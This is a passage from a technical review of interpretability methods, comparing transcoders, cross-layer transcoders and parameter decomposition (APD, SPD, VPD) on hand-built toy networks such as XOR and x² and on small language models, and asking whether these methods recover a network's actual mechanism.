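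which equals the full penalty up to a constant factor and is cheap to compute by backpropagation. With this term in the loss, the datapoint latent disappeared. The latents for the first three inputs stayed slightly rotated.

Jacobian matching, like running PCA on gradients, helps by adding information that the original objective did not include. That information is new only where the data are sparse. Matching the outputs at a repeated point does not fix the slopes around it, so the Jacobian adds information there. Where the data fill a whole region, matching the outputs already fixes the slopes. The two four-neuron networks for x² have identical outputs on [−1, 1], so their slopes there are also identical, and Jacobian matching on that range cannot distinguish them.

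A transcoder can also learn latents with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but strongly affect the Jacobian. For example, at x = 1, ReLU(100x − 99.99) has a slope of 100 but a value of only 0.01. Olah observed this problem in transcoders and found that the tanh penalty helped significantly.

Olah wants transcoders to match the Jacobian more closely than they do now, but doesn't think the match should be perfect if the layer is in superposition. Suppose ten neurons together compute one feature, and each of them also helps compute other features. When only that one feature is present, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value, which is the strength of the pathway that computes the feature, and nine small ones that come from the neurons' roles in other features. A transcoder that reproduced the nine small ones would be modelling interference.

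Olah asks readers to have low confidence in all of the results and to treat them like preliminary experiments a colleague describes for a few minutes at a lab meeting. He presents Jacobian matching as a sign that the problem is tractable, but does not claim it is the best solution.

### Transcoders on language models

The Jacobian can also be used to score transcoders on models whose mechanism nobody knows. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the cosine similarity between each transcoder's Jacobian and that of the original layer. Larger transcoders seemed less faithful than smaller ones. An alternative design, whose units each apply a whole linear map to the input, scored substantially higher. Part of that gap comes from the architecture, because a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond to changes in at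 most 50 directions of its input.

Lindsey and colleagues also describe a possible example of an unfaithful account. Their transcoders represented addition with what was in effect a lookup table, using latents for individual sums, such as a 6 and a 9 giving a last digit of 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers in a geometric structure that lets simple transformations perform addition, and a lookup table would hide that structure.

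Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a Jacobian similarity of only about 0.3 for a transcoder on the language model Gemma 3 4B. Latents that had copied a single neuron, with similar input and output directions, reached the same 0.3 on their own, while all the others together reached about 0.05. When they retrained the transcoder from a different random start, most of the latents that reappeared were also neuron copies. They warn that they tested only responses to very small changes, and that superposition within a layer might still be real in some models.

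In another experiment, they trained a new MLP to imitate one of Gemma's. It had the same design and the same number of neurons (10,240), so it could have reproduced the original mechanism. It left just 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7 on both the input and output sides, and 52.2% had one above 0.9. An imitation with an eighth as many neurons still explained about 85% of the variance, but fewer than 1% of the original neurons had a counterpart.

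Transcoders do better when the layer they imitate is itself sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, in which exactly 8 of a layer's 8,192 neurons can be active at once. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and compared the results with the directions that the layer's neurons write, which are the ground truth. The average best cosine similarity with these directions was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random latents would score about 0.24.

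This result is surprising because the conditions were ideal for the SAE. The layer's outputs were sums of a few fixed directions, and the SAE was given the outputs it had to reconstruct, while the transcoder had to predict them. The transcoder still did better at different sparsity levels and against other SAE designs, so its advantage doesn't depend on copying the exact form of the layer. But its average of 0.709 is well short of full recovery, even though its error was only 1% of the variance.

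### Skipping a step

Olah notes that a transcoder can stray only so far from the model's mechanism, because it replaces one layer at a time and its output has to match the model's after each layer. Similarly, two sorting programs forced to have the same memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) loosen this constraint.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of latents for each layer, and each latent can write to that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder for each. Researchers introduced CLTs because similar latents often appear in layer after layer, which makes circuits large and repetitive. If several layers build up one feature together, a CLT can represent it with one latent. The danger is that a CLT can also use one latent when a later layer computes something new from an earlier layer's results.

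*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), by Lange and others, tests this on a hand-built network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two layers. The four neurons of the first layer detect the possible differences:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
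- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If a and b are equal, both are zero. The second layer has one neuron,

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which equals 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The four inputs, the four intermediate values and the output each have a direction of their own, so there is no superposition to complicate matters.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents for each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity, no second-layer latent activated. Instead, eight first-layer latents produced both layers' outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four input combinations that make the formula true, and directly wrote all the intermediate values and the final answer. Each of the other four detected that one of the XORs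 was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

Ordinary per-layer transcoders, trained for comparison, also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the two steps. The second-layer latents took input only from e, f, g and h, and switched on only when the formula was true.

Intervening on the network shows that the CLT has the wrong mechanism. If we stop the first layer's outputs from reaching the second layer, the network's answer is always 0. Someone who read the circuit off the CLT would expect the answer to stay the same, because in the CLT the final answer doesn't depend on the first layer's outputs.

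The loss explains why this happens. The researchers point out that once a latent is active, writing to another layer adds little or nothing to the penalty. Some CLTs limit the number of active latents, so extra decoders are free. Others multiply each latent's value by the length of all its decoder vectors joined together, and this length grows slowly. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the first layer has to output two ones and the second layer has to output one. A single latent that writes all three has a joint decoder of length √3, so it costs 1.73λ. One latent for each layer costs (√2 + 1)λ, or 2.41λ. (The researchers rescaled the activations before training, so the actual figures would differ.)

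They suggest adding up the lengths of the decoder vectors separately for each layer. The penalty would then be 2.41λ for both the single latent and the faithful solution, so neither would have an advantage. They hadn't tried this when they proposed it. Another researcher tried such a penalty on the language model Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the active latents were spread across layers.

In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had roughly the same number in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, CLT circuits attributed nearly all of the model's top prediction to latents in the first two layers, while per-layer transcoders attributed it evenly across layers.

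These patterns fit the theory, but the researchers acknowledge that without a known mechanism they can't rule out that the CLT is right and the per-layer transcoders are showing intermediate steps that don't exist. The toy network is also unusually easy to replace with a lookup table, since it has only 16 possible inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from two other CLTs, where the more a latent used its connections to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93).

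*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with a mechanism that researchers had already partly worked out. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence about a war that began in 1711, certain neurons make end years after the start year more likely and earlier ones less likely. The CLT contained relevant latents, including some that respond to large numbers in many contexts. But while the neurons' effect changes with the start year, the most influential latent's effect didn't clearly change, and it could make 62 more likely as the end year even when the start year was 90. Goodfire chose the latents using a single prompt and measured each one in isolation, which may account for some of the difference.

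### Are correct predictions enough?

After the Boolean experiment, one commenter wanted to see inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the CLT and the network gave different outputs. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange liked the proposed test but held that "faithfulness is a stronger claim than OOD [out-of-distribution] generalization". Two models that multiply any numbers perfectly would give the same output for every input, but they would have different circuits if one used repeated addition and the other used the method children learn at school.

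The Boolean network supplies a case almost as clean as the multiplication example. A single layer of four neurons can compute the final answer directly, as the sum of

- ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)
- ReLU(a − b + d − c − 3)
- ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3)
- ReLU(b − a + d − c − 3)

Each neuron detects one of the four true combinations. This shallow network gives the same output as the two-layer network on all 16 inputs and on every fractional input between −1 and 1.

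| Test | Two-layer network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, −0.9, 0.8, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), with e, f, g and h set to zero | 0 | 1 |

So the commenter's test could miss this particular shortcut unless the tester went outside the range from −1 to 1, though the trained CLT has different weights and might be easier to detect. Setting the intermediate values to zero reveals the difference on an input from the training data.

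That suggests the two sides are closer than they sound. A claim about mechanism also implies what will happen when someone changes part of the network. Two multiplication programs that agree on every input will respond differently if we corrupt a partial result. This difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to forecast the outputs of an unmodified model, but it does matter to someone who wants to edit the model or check whether it carried out the intermediate steps of a calculation.

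Another commenter asked why a one-layer account should count as unfaithful, since one layer can compute the whole function. Lange answered that the real circuit has two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task. That answer is hard to dispute for a hand-built network, but applying it to a trained network requires assuming that there is one correct account to find.

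### Does a known function fix one mechanism?

Different networks can compute the same function in different ways, as the two four-neuron networks for x² do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask the harder question of whether more than one explanation of a single trained network can pass the usual tests for a good explanation.

One study trained networks on Boolean functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. It considered two strategies for finding an explanation. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then works out what its neurons compute. In the second, the researcher starts from a possible algorithm and looks for places in the network that behave like its intermediate values. Swapping in activations from another input at those places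 should change the output as the algorithm predicts.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer. In a network trained on XOR, the first strategy found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. Each had an average of about 536 valid interpretations, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations of a function with four possible inputs. The second strategy found 159 perfect mappings between algorithms and the network, counting only mappings without superfluous parts. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in a larger network trained on images of handwritten digits.

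A hand-built example shows how such numbers can arise. This network takes inputs of 0 or 1 and counts any output above ¼ as true:

- Hidden neurons: ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(a + b), ReLU(a + b − 1)
- Output weights: (½, ½, ½, −1)

The first two neurons compute XOR by detecting a difference between the inputs. The last two compute it by adding the inputs and subtracting 2 if both are on. Six of the 15 possible groups of neurons reproduce XOR perfectly when the remaining neurons are set to zero. Only these two pairs contain no unnecessary neurons. The other four groups are a pair with one or both of the remaining neurons added.

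The output also has more than one interpretation. The first pair of neurons are never both active, so "first OR second" and "first XOR second" both describe the output on every input. If we forced both neurons on, the output would be 1, which counts as true and so fits OR but not XOR.

But this network's weights show that it does both calculations and adds them together. Multiple circuits pass because the test checks only whether part of the network is sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, and a network with a backup method contains more than one sufficient part. So researchers who find many passing circuits may learn more about the test's weakness than about the network. The existence of several passing circuits is still a serious problem on large models, where researchers usually find one and stop looking.

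Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. One option they discuss is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the model. If uniqueness matters, for example because people want to feel they understand the model, researchers need to use stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

Others have questioned whether different circuits amount to different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task the same, and reports circuits that differ in structure but carry out the same computation. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which accepts the premise of Méloux and colleagues, varied seven of the choices researchers make in finding and scoring circuits, and the circuits it obtained were not functionally interchangeable. The XOR network above contains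 both cases, since adding a spare neuron to a pair does not change its method, while the two pairs use different methods.

The problem may also be smaller in some situations than the toy networks suggest. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines language models from three families as they answer ordinary questions. For each answer, it tests every subset of the small group of neurons that a researcher would normally report. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. But this search can't find a backup method that uses entirely different neurons.

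Researchers have no agreed rule for when two explanations count as the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose conditions based on how similar the models' internal representations are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a particular model is a well-defined question, so explanations that predict the same outputs needn't be equally good. In a small network with known weights, a tester can apply that idea by changing each neuron in turn and rejecting any explanation that predicts the wrong result. On the XOR network, the tester would reject both pairs as complete explanations, because each implies that the other two neurons do nothing, but switching those neurons off halves the output whenever XOR is true.

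## Decomposing the weights of networks that compute many functions

A transcoder has its own weights, so it can compute a layer's outputs by a different method than the layer uses. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the weights of the network under study into a sum of parameter components, each meant to be one mechanism. Calculations in this section without a named source are original to this report.

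*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the approach in January 2025 with three requirements. The components have to sum to the network's weights, any one input should require as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible, which mostly means low in rank. A rank-one weight matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices.

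The two-neuron network for |x| has input weights (1, −1), which split into the rank-one pieces (1, 0) and (0, −1). When x is positive, the piece (0, −1) only pushes the second neuron further below zero, so removing any part of it leaves the output unchanged. Every input therefore requires just one piece, and the split matches the network's mechanism.

### From attributions to random removal

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains a set of components P₁, …, P_C, each as large as the whole network. For every input, APD estimates how much each component matters, keeps the top few, and runs the network with those alone. The training loss adds up three terms, with a coefficient on each of the last two:

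L_faithfulness = ‖θ − (P₁ + … + P_C)‖²

L_minimality = D( f(x | θ), f(x | sum of the top components) )

L_simplicity = Σ λᵖ, over the singular values λ of the top components

Here θ is the network's weights, f(x | θ) is its output, and D measures the difference between two outputs. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of its directions. With p below 1, the last term is smallest when most singular values are zero, which means the matrix has low rank.

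These terms are motivated by description length. We could describe what the network does on one input by listing the components it uses. Naming one of C components takes log₂C bits, and each unit of its rank takes some further bits. If two rank-one pieces always occur together, merging them saves log₂C bits because we name one component instead of two.

A decomposition can sum to the right weights and still give a false explanation. Someone could construct a set of networks, each good at one task and unrelated to the real mechanism, and define one last component as θ minus their sum. The components would then sum exactly to θ, and each task would need only one component. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* therefore also requires that the unused components can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

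Checking every combination is infeasible, so APD uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to estimate the effect of removing a component. The estimate can be poor near a corner. For example, in the four-neuron x² network at x = 1, removing the input weights of the two neurons for positive x lowers the output by 1, but the gradient estimate is 1.5. The estimate is too large because ReLU(x − ½) reaches zero halfway through the removal and can't fall further.

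Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced most of this machinery in June 2025. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

Each piece reads from the direction V and writes to the direction U. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Storing a piece as two vectors takes far less memory than storing a copy of the whole network. SPD has no simplicity loss because every piece already has rank one.

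It also has no fixed number of active pieces. For each piece, a very small auxiliary network looks at how much of the direction V is present in the incoming activations and predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, and a piece with importance 0 shrinks by a random amount. The loss has four terms:

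- the squared difference between W and the sum of the pieces, as in APD
- the change in the network's output when SPD shrinks pieces in all matrices at once
- the same change when it shrinks pieces in one matrix at a time
- the sum of gᵖ over all pieces

The output terms penalise rating a piece as unimportant when the network needs it, and the last term penalises rating any piece as important. SPD removes pieces and measures the effect on the output, whereas APD used a gradient to estimate importance.

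### More features than dimensions

Both methods faced Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, which squeezes its inputs into fewer dimensions and then restores them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the model stores one input. A column matters only when its input is on, so the expected mechanisms are the individual columns. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into perpendicular rank-one pieces, couldn't find them because it returns at most two pieces when there are two hidden dimensions.

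The researchers scored the recovered columns against the true ones by their best-match cosine similarity, averaged over the columns, and by the ratio of their lengths. They tested one model with five inputs in two dimensions and another with 40 inputs in ten dimensions.

| Network | APD cosine | APD length ratio | SPD cosine | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
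| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with hidden identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with hidden identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The cosines in two dimensions are weaker evidence than they look, because SPD had 20 pieces available and 20 random directions in a plane would score about 0.98. In ten dimensions, 100 random directions would score only about 0.7, so the cosines there are much stronger evidence. The length ratio separates the methods better. APD's columns were about a tenth too short in the smaller model. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity loss, which shrinks the components while the faithfulness loss pulls them back toward full size. APD was also brittle in two dimensions, where it worked only after a change to how it computed attributions.

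In the last two rows, the researchers made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the squeezing and the restoring. A transcoder trained on this layer can keep improving its sparsity by adding latents for finer and finer categories of input. Parameter decomposition shouldn't do this, because its pieces have to sum to the identity.

The five-input model shows why. It stores its inputs in five directions spaced 72° apart. Two pieces that are always active sum exactly to the identity. Five pieces, one per direction and each passing on only its own, sum to 2½ times the identity. If they are scaled down to sum to the identity, each piece passes on only 40% of its input, so the network needs the other pieces too.

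SPD found this answer. It had 20 pieces available for each matrix and used five for the columns of W and two for the identity. The rest shrank to almost nothing. APD did not find the expected mechanisms.

### Fifty neurons for 100 functions

In the most disputed of these test networks, each of 100 inputs is on 1% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix places the inputs in a vector of 1,000 numbers. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads this vector and adds its result back, and the transpose of the fixed matrix reads out 100 outputs. Training asks for

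yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

The vector already carries the xᵢ term, so the neurons only have to supply 100 ReLU functions, twice as many as there are neurons.

The trained network had a lower error than the obvious strategy, which is to give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the rest. It treated all 100 inputs about equally but fell short on each, with an output of about 1.6 instead of 2 for an input of 1. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* calls this compressed computation. The team chose a new term because they suspected, but couldn't establish, that the network was doing something different from computation in superposition.

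APD produced components that each handled one input, using the same neurons as the original network. The team tested them by removing half of the components at random. The output stayed almost unchanged if the components for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply if those were also removed. Some components also helped handle a second input, so removing them raised the error whenever that input was active.

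The number of active components was hard to set. An average of one input is active at a time, but the team allowed 1.28 active components so that a batch of data would almost never contain more active inputs than active components. At this setting, APD spread some functions over several components. When the team lowered the number to 1, more components computed two functions each.

SPD split the input weight matrix into 100 pieces, one per input. This matched APD's result, though SPD had exactly 100 pieces available. For the output weights, APD had found about 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found 50 pieces that were nearly all active whatever the input. Those 50 pieces amount to a single rank-50 mechanism that passes on the whole layer's result.

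Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were originally unsure which of these was the ground truth. They now favour the single mechanism and attribute APD's answer to a poor choice of the number of active components. SPD's pieces matched the original neurons more closely, none of them performed part of the computation for another input, and the result agreed better with theoretical predictions that were unpublished at the time.

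The hidden identity gives another reason to prefer SPD's result. One hundred inputs produce 100 patterns of activity in only 50 neurons. These patterns can't all be independent, just as five directions in a plane can't be, so a piece of the output matrix that responds to one pattern must also respond to some of the others.

But the test had changed. Two of the three people who wrote the SPD paper had led the work on APD, and they used SPD's result to correct the answer by which they judged APD. SPD also gave APD's answer when the penalty on importance was too strong, splitting the output matrix into approximately one piece per function. Later work found that this splitting largely disappears when the training procedure is fixed so that SPD can no longer multiply pieces by slightly negative numbers. *Weights Read and Write Features* states the general difficulty that a weight matrix usually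 has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone do not specify which one the model uses on its data.

### Does the network compute 100 functions?

The network also may not do what its name suggests. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues argue that the network's low error comes from an unintended feature of the set-up.

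Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but not quite. Their typical overlap is about 0.03, so reading input i from the vector also picks up a little of every other active input. The training target has no such terms, and the neurons have to cancel them. Their real task is therefore

ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix containing the overlaps with their signs reversed. Bhagat and colleagues separated the two parts and found that the network's gains grew with the size of M and vanished when they removed it.

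On the clean task, a layer of 50 neurons can't do better than ignoring half of the 100 functions, at least when one input is on and equals 1. The 100 correct results are then perpendicular vectors of length 1. The layer can only produce results in a 50-dimensional space, and the squared distances from the 100 vectors to any such space add up to at least 50. Ignoring half the functions gives a total squared error of exactly 50, which matches this minimum.

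Sharing neurons can at best match this total error of 50. Suppose each neuron adds two inputs and writes half of its activation to each of the two corresponding outputs. An input of 1 then gives ½ at its own output, where 1 is correct, and ½ at its partner's, where 0 is correct. The squared error is ¼ + ¼ = ½ per input, or 50 over the 100 inputs.

The matrix M changes this, because the correct results are no longer perpendicular and lie more along some directions than others. By a rough estimate, the lowest possible total for positive inputs falls from 50 to about 29, while giving half the functions a neuron each now gives a total of about 60. The network can't reach 29, because the same neurons also have to supply Mx for negative inputs. To take advantage of M, the neurons should point along the 50 directions where the correct results are most concentrated. Bhagat and colleagues found that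 the learned neuron directions do concentrate in the space spanned by the eigenvectors for M's top 50 eigenvalues.

Splitting the network's input matrix into columns, one per input, still satisfies all the requirements for a decomposition, but the same split would satisfy them for almost any weights. When an input is off, its column is multiplied by zero, so removing the column doesn't change the output, whatever the network has learned.

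The network with shared neurons is an extreme case. Two inputs that share a neuron produce identical hidden activations, so nothing after the hidden layer can distinguish them, yet the network's input matrix would still split into 100 pieces. Finding 100 pieces therefore shows that SPD can discover the separate inputs' directions, which is an achievement when those directions are random in 1,000 dimensions, but it doesn't show that the network computes 100 different functions. Running SPD on the same network with random weights would be a useful control.

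A different training loss might produce a better test network. If training penalised the fourth power of the error, ignoring half the functions would still give a loss of 50 on the clean task, but sharing neurons in pairs would give a loss of only 12.5.

### Mechanisms spread over several layers

Some mechanisms may span more than one layer, which would make them hard to find one layer at a time. To test APD on such mechanisms, the APD team trained a network with two layers of 25 neurons on the 100-function task. They then trained 200 components, expecting many to go unused. The components used neurons from both layers, as they should, but more of them mixed two functions than in the one-layer network.

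Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the test and added a network with three layers of 17 neurons, which had to compute 102 functions. APD had struggled with networks of more than two layers. SPD found one set of pieces for each input, spread over all the layers, and combined the output matrices of all layers into one large mechanism. The results varied with the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the pieces made slightly larger contributions than the original neurons, and the researchers did not know why.

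These networks use the same kind of random embedding, so the doubt about what the neurons compute applies here too. Each piece that SPD finds also belongs to a single matrix, and the researchers grouped the pieces for each function themselves, which was easy because they knew the intended answer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* leaves a general method of grouping to future work.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to transformers and tested it on a toy model of induction instead of the 100-function task. In induction, the network continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current item and copying what followed. The method identified the attention heads that do this. Researchers had already described such heads in other models.

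### Removing the worst possible combination

Random removal was too easy a test for larger models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that a decomposition could pass this test even when removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces made the model perform worse than chance. With many pieces, a random sample is unlikely to include the damaging combinations.

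Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for those combinations. During training, an opposing optimiser adjusts how much of each unimportant piece to remove so as to make the output as wrong as possible, and the decomposition has to keep the output accurate anyway. This blocks a kind of lookup table in which each data point has its own component that gives the right output on that point alone. Someone could make up such components without examining the original network's mechanism, but the components would interfere with one another when combined.

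An opponent that could choose different removals for each input would be too strict a test. In a network that uses superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little noise to the output, and the noise mostly cancels. The opponent could remove only the pieces whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise no longer cancels and a good decomposition fails the test. VPD therefore makes its opponent use the same removals for many inputs, so the noise on any particular input is harder to exploit.

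VPD also adds a penalty on pieces that are active often. A sum of two unrelated mechanisms can still have rank one, and SPD's losses don't favor separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical construction with 64 rank-one circuits in groups of eight, where each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix. Eight pieces that each combine eight circuits would satisfy SPD's losses. In their own decompositions, they noticed pieces with two apparently unrelated roles, one when the incoming activations pointed along the piece's reading direction and another when they pointed the opposite way.

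VPD has five losses, which cover the worst removals, random removals, importance, frequency, and any part of the weights that the pieces leave out. The researchers applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 of them were active at each position in a text.

This result can't be compared with a known mechanism, but two checks suggest that the decomposition is incomplete. The first tests it against a stronger opponent. The table gives the divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models, where 0 means the outputs are identical. For comparison, a model that gave every word fragment the same probability would score about 8.

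| Optimisation steps for the opponent | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Because of noise, Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, but they expect that much more robustness is achievable. For the other check, they decomposed the same model from two different random starts, and the best-matching pieces had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5.

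*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests testing the method against a known answer in a language model by inserting an identity matrix and checking whether the method returns it as a single component, as it did in the toy model.

### When the network does the job twice

Asking for as few components as possible also risks missing some of a network's mechanisms. If two mechanisms can each do the same job alone, the loss is lower when the decomposition includes only one.

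Suppose two mechanisms each add 10 to the score of the correct answer among 16 options, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The correct answer's probability is almost exactly 1 with both mechanisms and 0.9993 with only one. Leaving one mechanism out of the explanation therefore barely reduces accuracy. Adversarial removal doesn't reveal the omission, because the opponent is never allowed to remove the mechanism that the decomposition does report.

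Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, built a toy network to show this. It has two attention layers and must copy a number from 1 to 15 to the next position. During training they switched off each layer 40% of the time, but never both at once, so each layer had to learn to copy the number on its own. The final projection has no duplicate, so it is always necessary.

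They then applied a targeted form of VPD, which explains only a chosen set of inputs and puts everything else into one large leftover component. This method missed many of the attention pieces. To detect such omissions, they removed each reported piece from the full network and, separately, from a version made of the reported pieces alone. If the method missed a duplicate of a piece, removing that piece does little harm to the full network and much more to the reduced one.

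The test works only when a duplicate almost completely makes up for removing a piece, so it covers a small fraction of the pieces. On language models, it found no sign of missing duplicates in a decomposition of how a model completes "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", but it found preliminary signs of them in one that covered all code in CSS, the language for styling web pages. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that decompositions using the full data haven't solved the problem either. Missing a duplicate matters in practice because someone who deletes a fact from a model by removing the reported mechanism may leave a working copy behind.

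Whether a decomposition drops a duplicate depends partly on which output it has to match. In the hand-built XOR network, two pairs of neurons each compute the whole function. A decomposition that had to match the exact output would keep both pairs, because removing one halves the output. If it only had to match the answer "true" or "false", it would need only one pair.

The targeted method did well on networks without planted duplicates. Given three of the inputs to the 100-function network, it returned exactly the three corresponding pieces of the input matrix. It worked with as few as five available pieces, while a full decomposition needs at least 100, and it converged in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

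In the hidden-identity model, the pieces recovered depend on the choice of data. When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted one input, they recovered only the piece of the identity that carries that input's direction. When they targeted three inputs that together span the plane, they recovered both pieces.

### What a decomposition of the x² network would return

None of the test networks described above computes x² or any other polynomial. The rest of this argument, about the hand-built x² networks, is original to this report and does not come from an experiment.

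The four-neuron network has one input and one output. Its input weights form a single column, (1, −1, 1, −1), and its output weights form a single row, (½, ½, 1, 1), so both matrices have rank one. SPD could satisfy all its losses with one piece per matrix, and the direction that the output piece reads would then have a cosine of 1 with the readout direction. Neither PCA nor an ordinary SAE reached a cosine of 1, but SPD's score would mean very little because the piece would be a copy of the output weights.

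SPD could also split each matrix into two pieces, one for positive x and one for negative x. The input weights would split into (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0, −1), and the output weights into (½, 0, 1, 0) and (0, ½, 0, 1). For positive x, removing any part of the pieces for negative x doesn't change the output. Each matrix still needs only one piece per input, so SPD's losses are the same for both decompositions.

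VPD's penalty on frequent use breaks the tie. A piece that is active on all N inputs has a penalty of log₂(1 + N) per input. Two pieces that are each active on half the inputs have a total penalty of log₂(1 + N/2) per input, which is lower by almost 1. VPD should therefore produce the split, which would match the mechanism, because the network treats positive and negative inputs separately. But each half of the output weights has a cosine of only 0.71 with the readout direction. A tester who scored single pieces would conclude that VPD did worse than SPD on the readout direction, even though the two halves add up to it exactly.

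The second four-neuron network, which computes the same line from left to right, has no such split. Its input weights are (1, 1, 1, 1) and its output weights are (−3/2, 1, 1, 1). At x = −1, the neuron ReLU(x + ½) is off, but removing its input weight would switch it on because its bias is positive. VPD should therefore return one piece for each matrix. This would distinguish the two networks, whereas output matching and Jacobian matching on [−1, 1] cannot.

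Even so, neither answer explains the parabola. The biases help to place the corners, but APD and SPD don't decompose them and instead treat them as one extra component that is always active. The values that put corners at ½ and −½ therefore fall outside the decomposition. The pieces contain the slopes, but only as the original weights in their original order. Someone would still have to work out that the slope rises by 1 at each corner and that the corners are evenly spaced.

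Splitting the weights further, into one piece per neuron, would come closer to that explanation, but the losses penalize it. The network uses two neurons for x between ½ and 1, so a decomposition by neuron needs an average of 1.5 pieces per matrix instead of 1. The method is designed to separate mechanisms that operate on different inputs, whereas the hinges of one curve can be active on the same input.

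Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not the functional relationship between them. They also acknowledge that a short description of the parameters in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

Parameter decomposition should be more useful when a network computes many such curves, as in the imagined layer with 80,000 functions, because it could then separate the functions. The closest experiment is in an appendix to *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It uses a two-layer network, built by hand, that approximates four random curves, each a sum of a sine and a cosine, with ten ReLU neurons per curve. Four extra inputs, each on 5% of the time, control which curves the network adds to its output. A correct decomposition has four components, one for each curve.

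APD mostly found them, in a run the team describes as cherry-picked from many. Small changes to the settings led to very different results, some weights ended up in the wrong component, and some components contained weights that the original network doesn't have. The team suspected that the hand-built weights were part of the difficulty. A perfect run would have identified the ten neurons that belong to each curve, but it wouldn't have shown how their hinges add up to that curve.

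## Recovering a polynomial from the weights

Several methods skip the decomposition and try to recover the function directly. They take a trained network's weights and return a polynomial that approximates the network's output. Calculations in this section without a named source are original to this report.

### Expanding every neuron around zero

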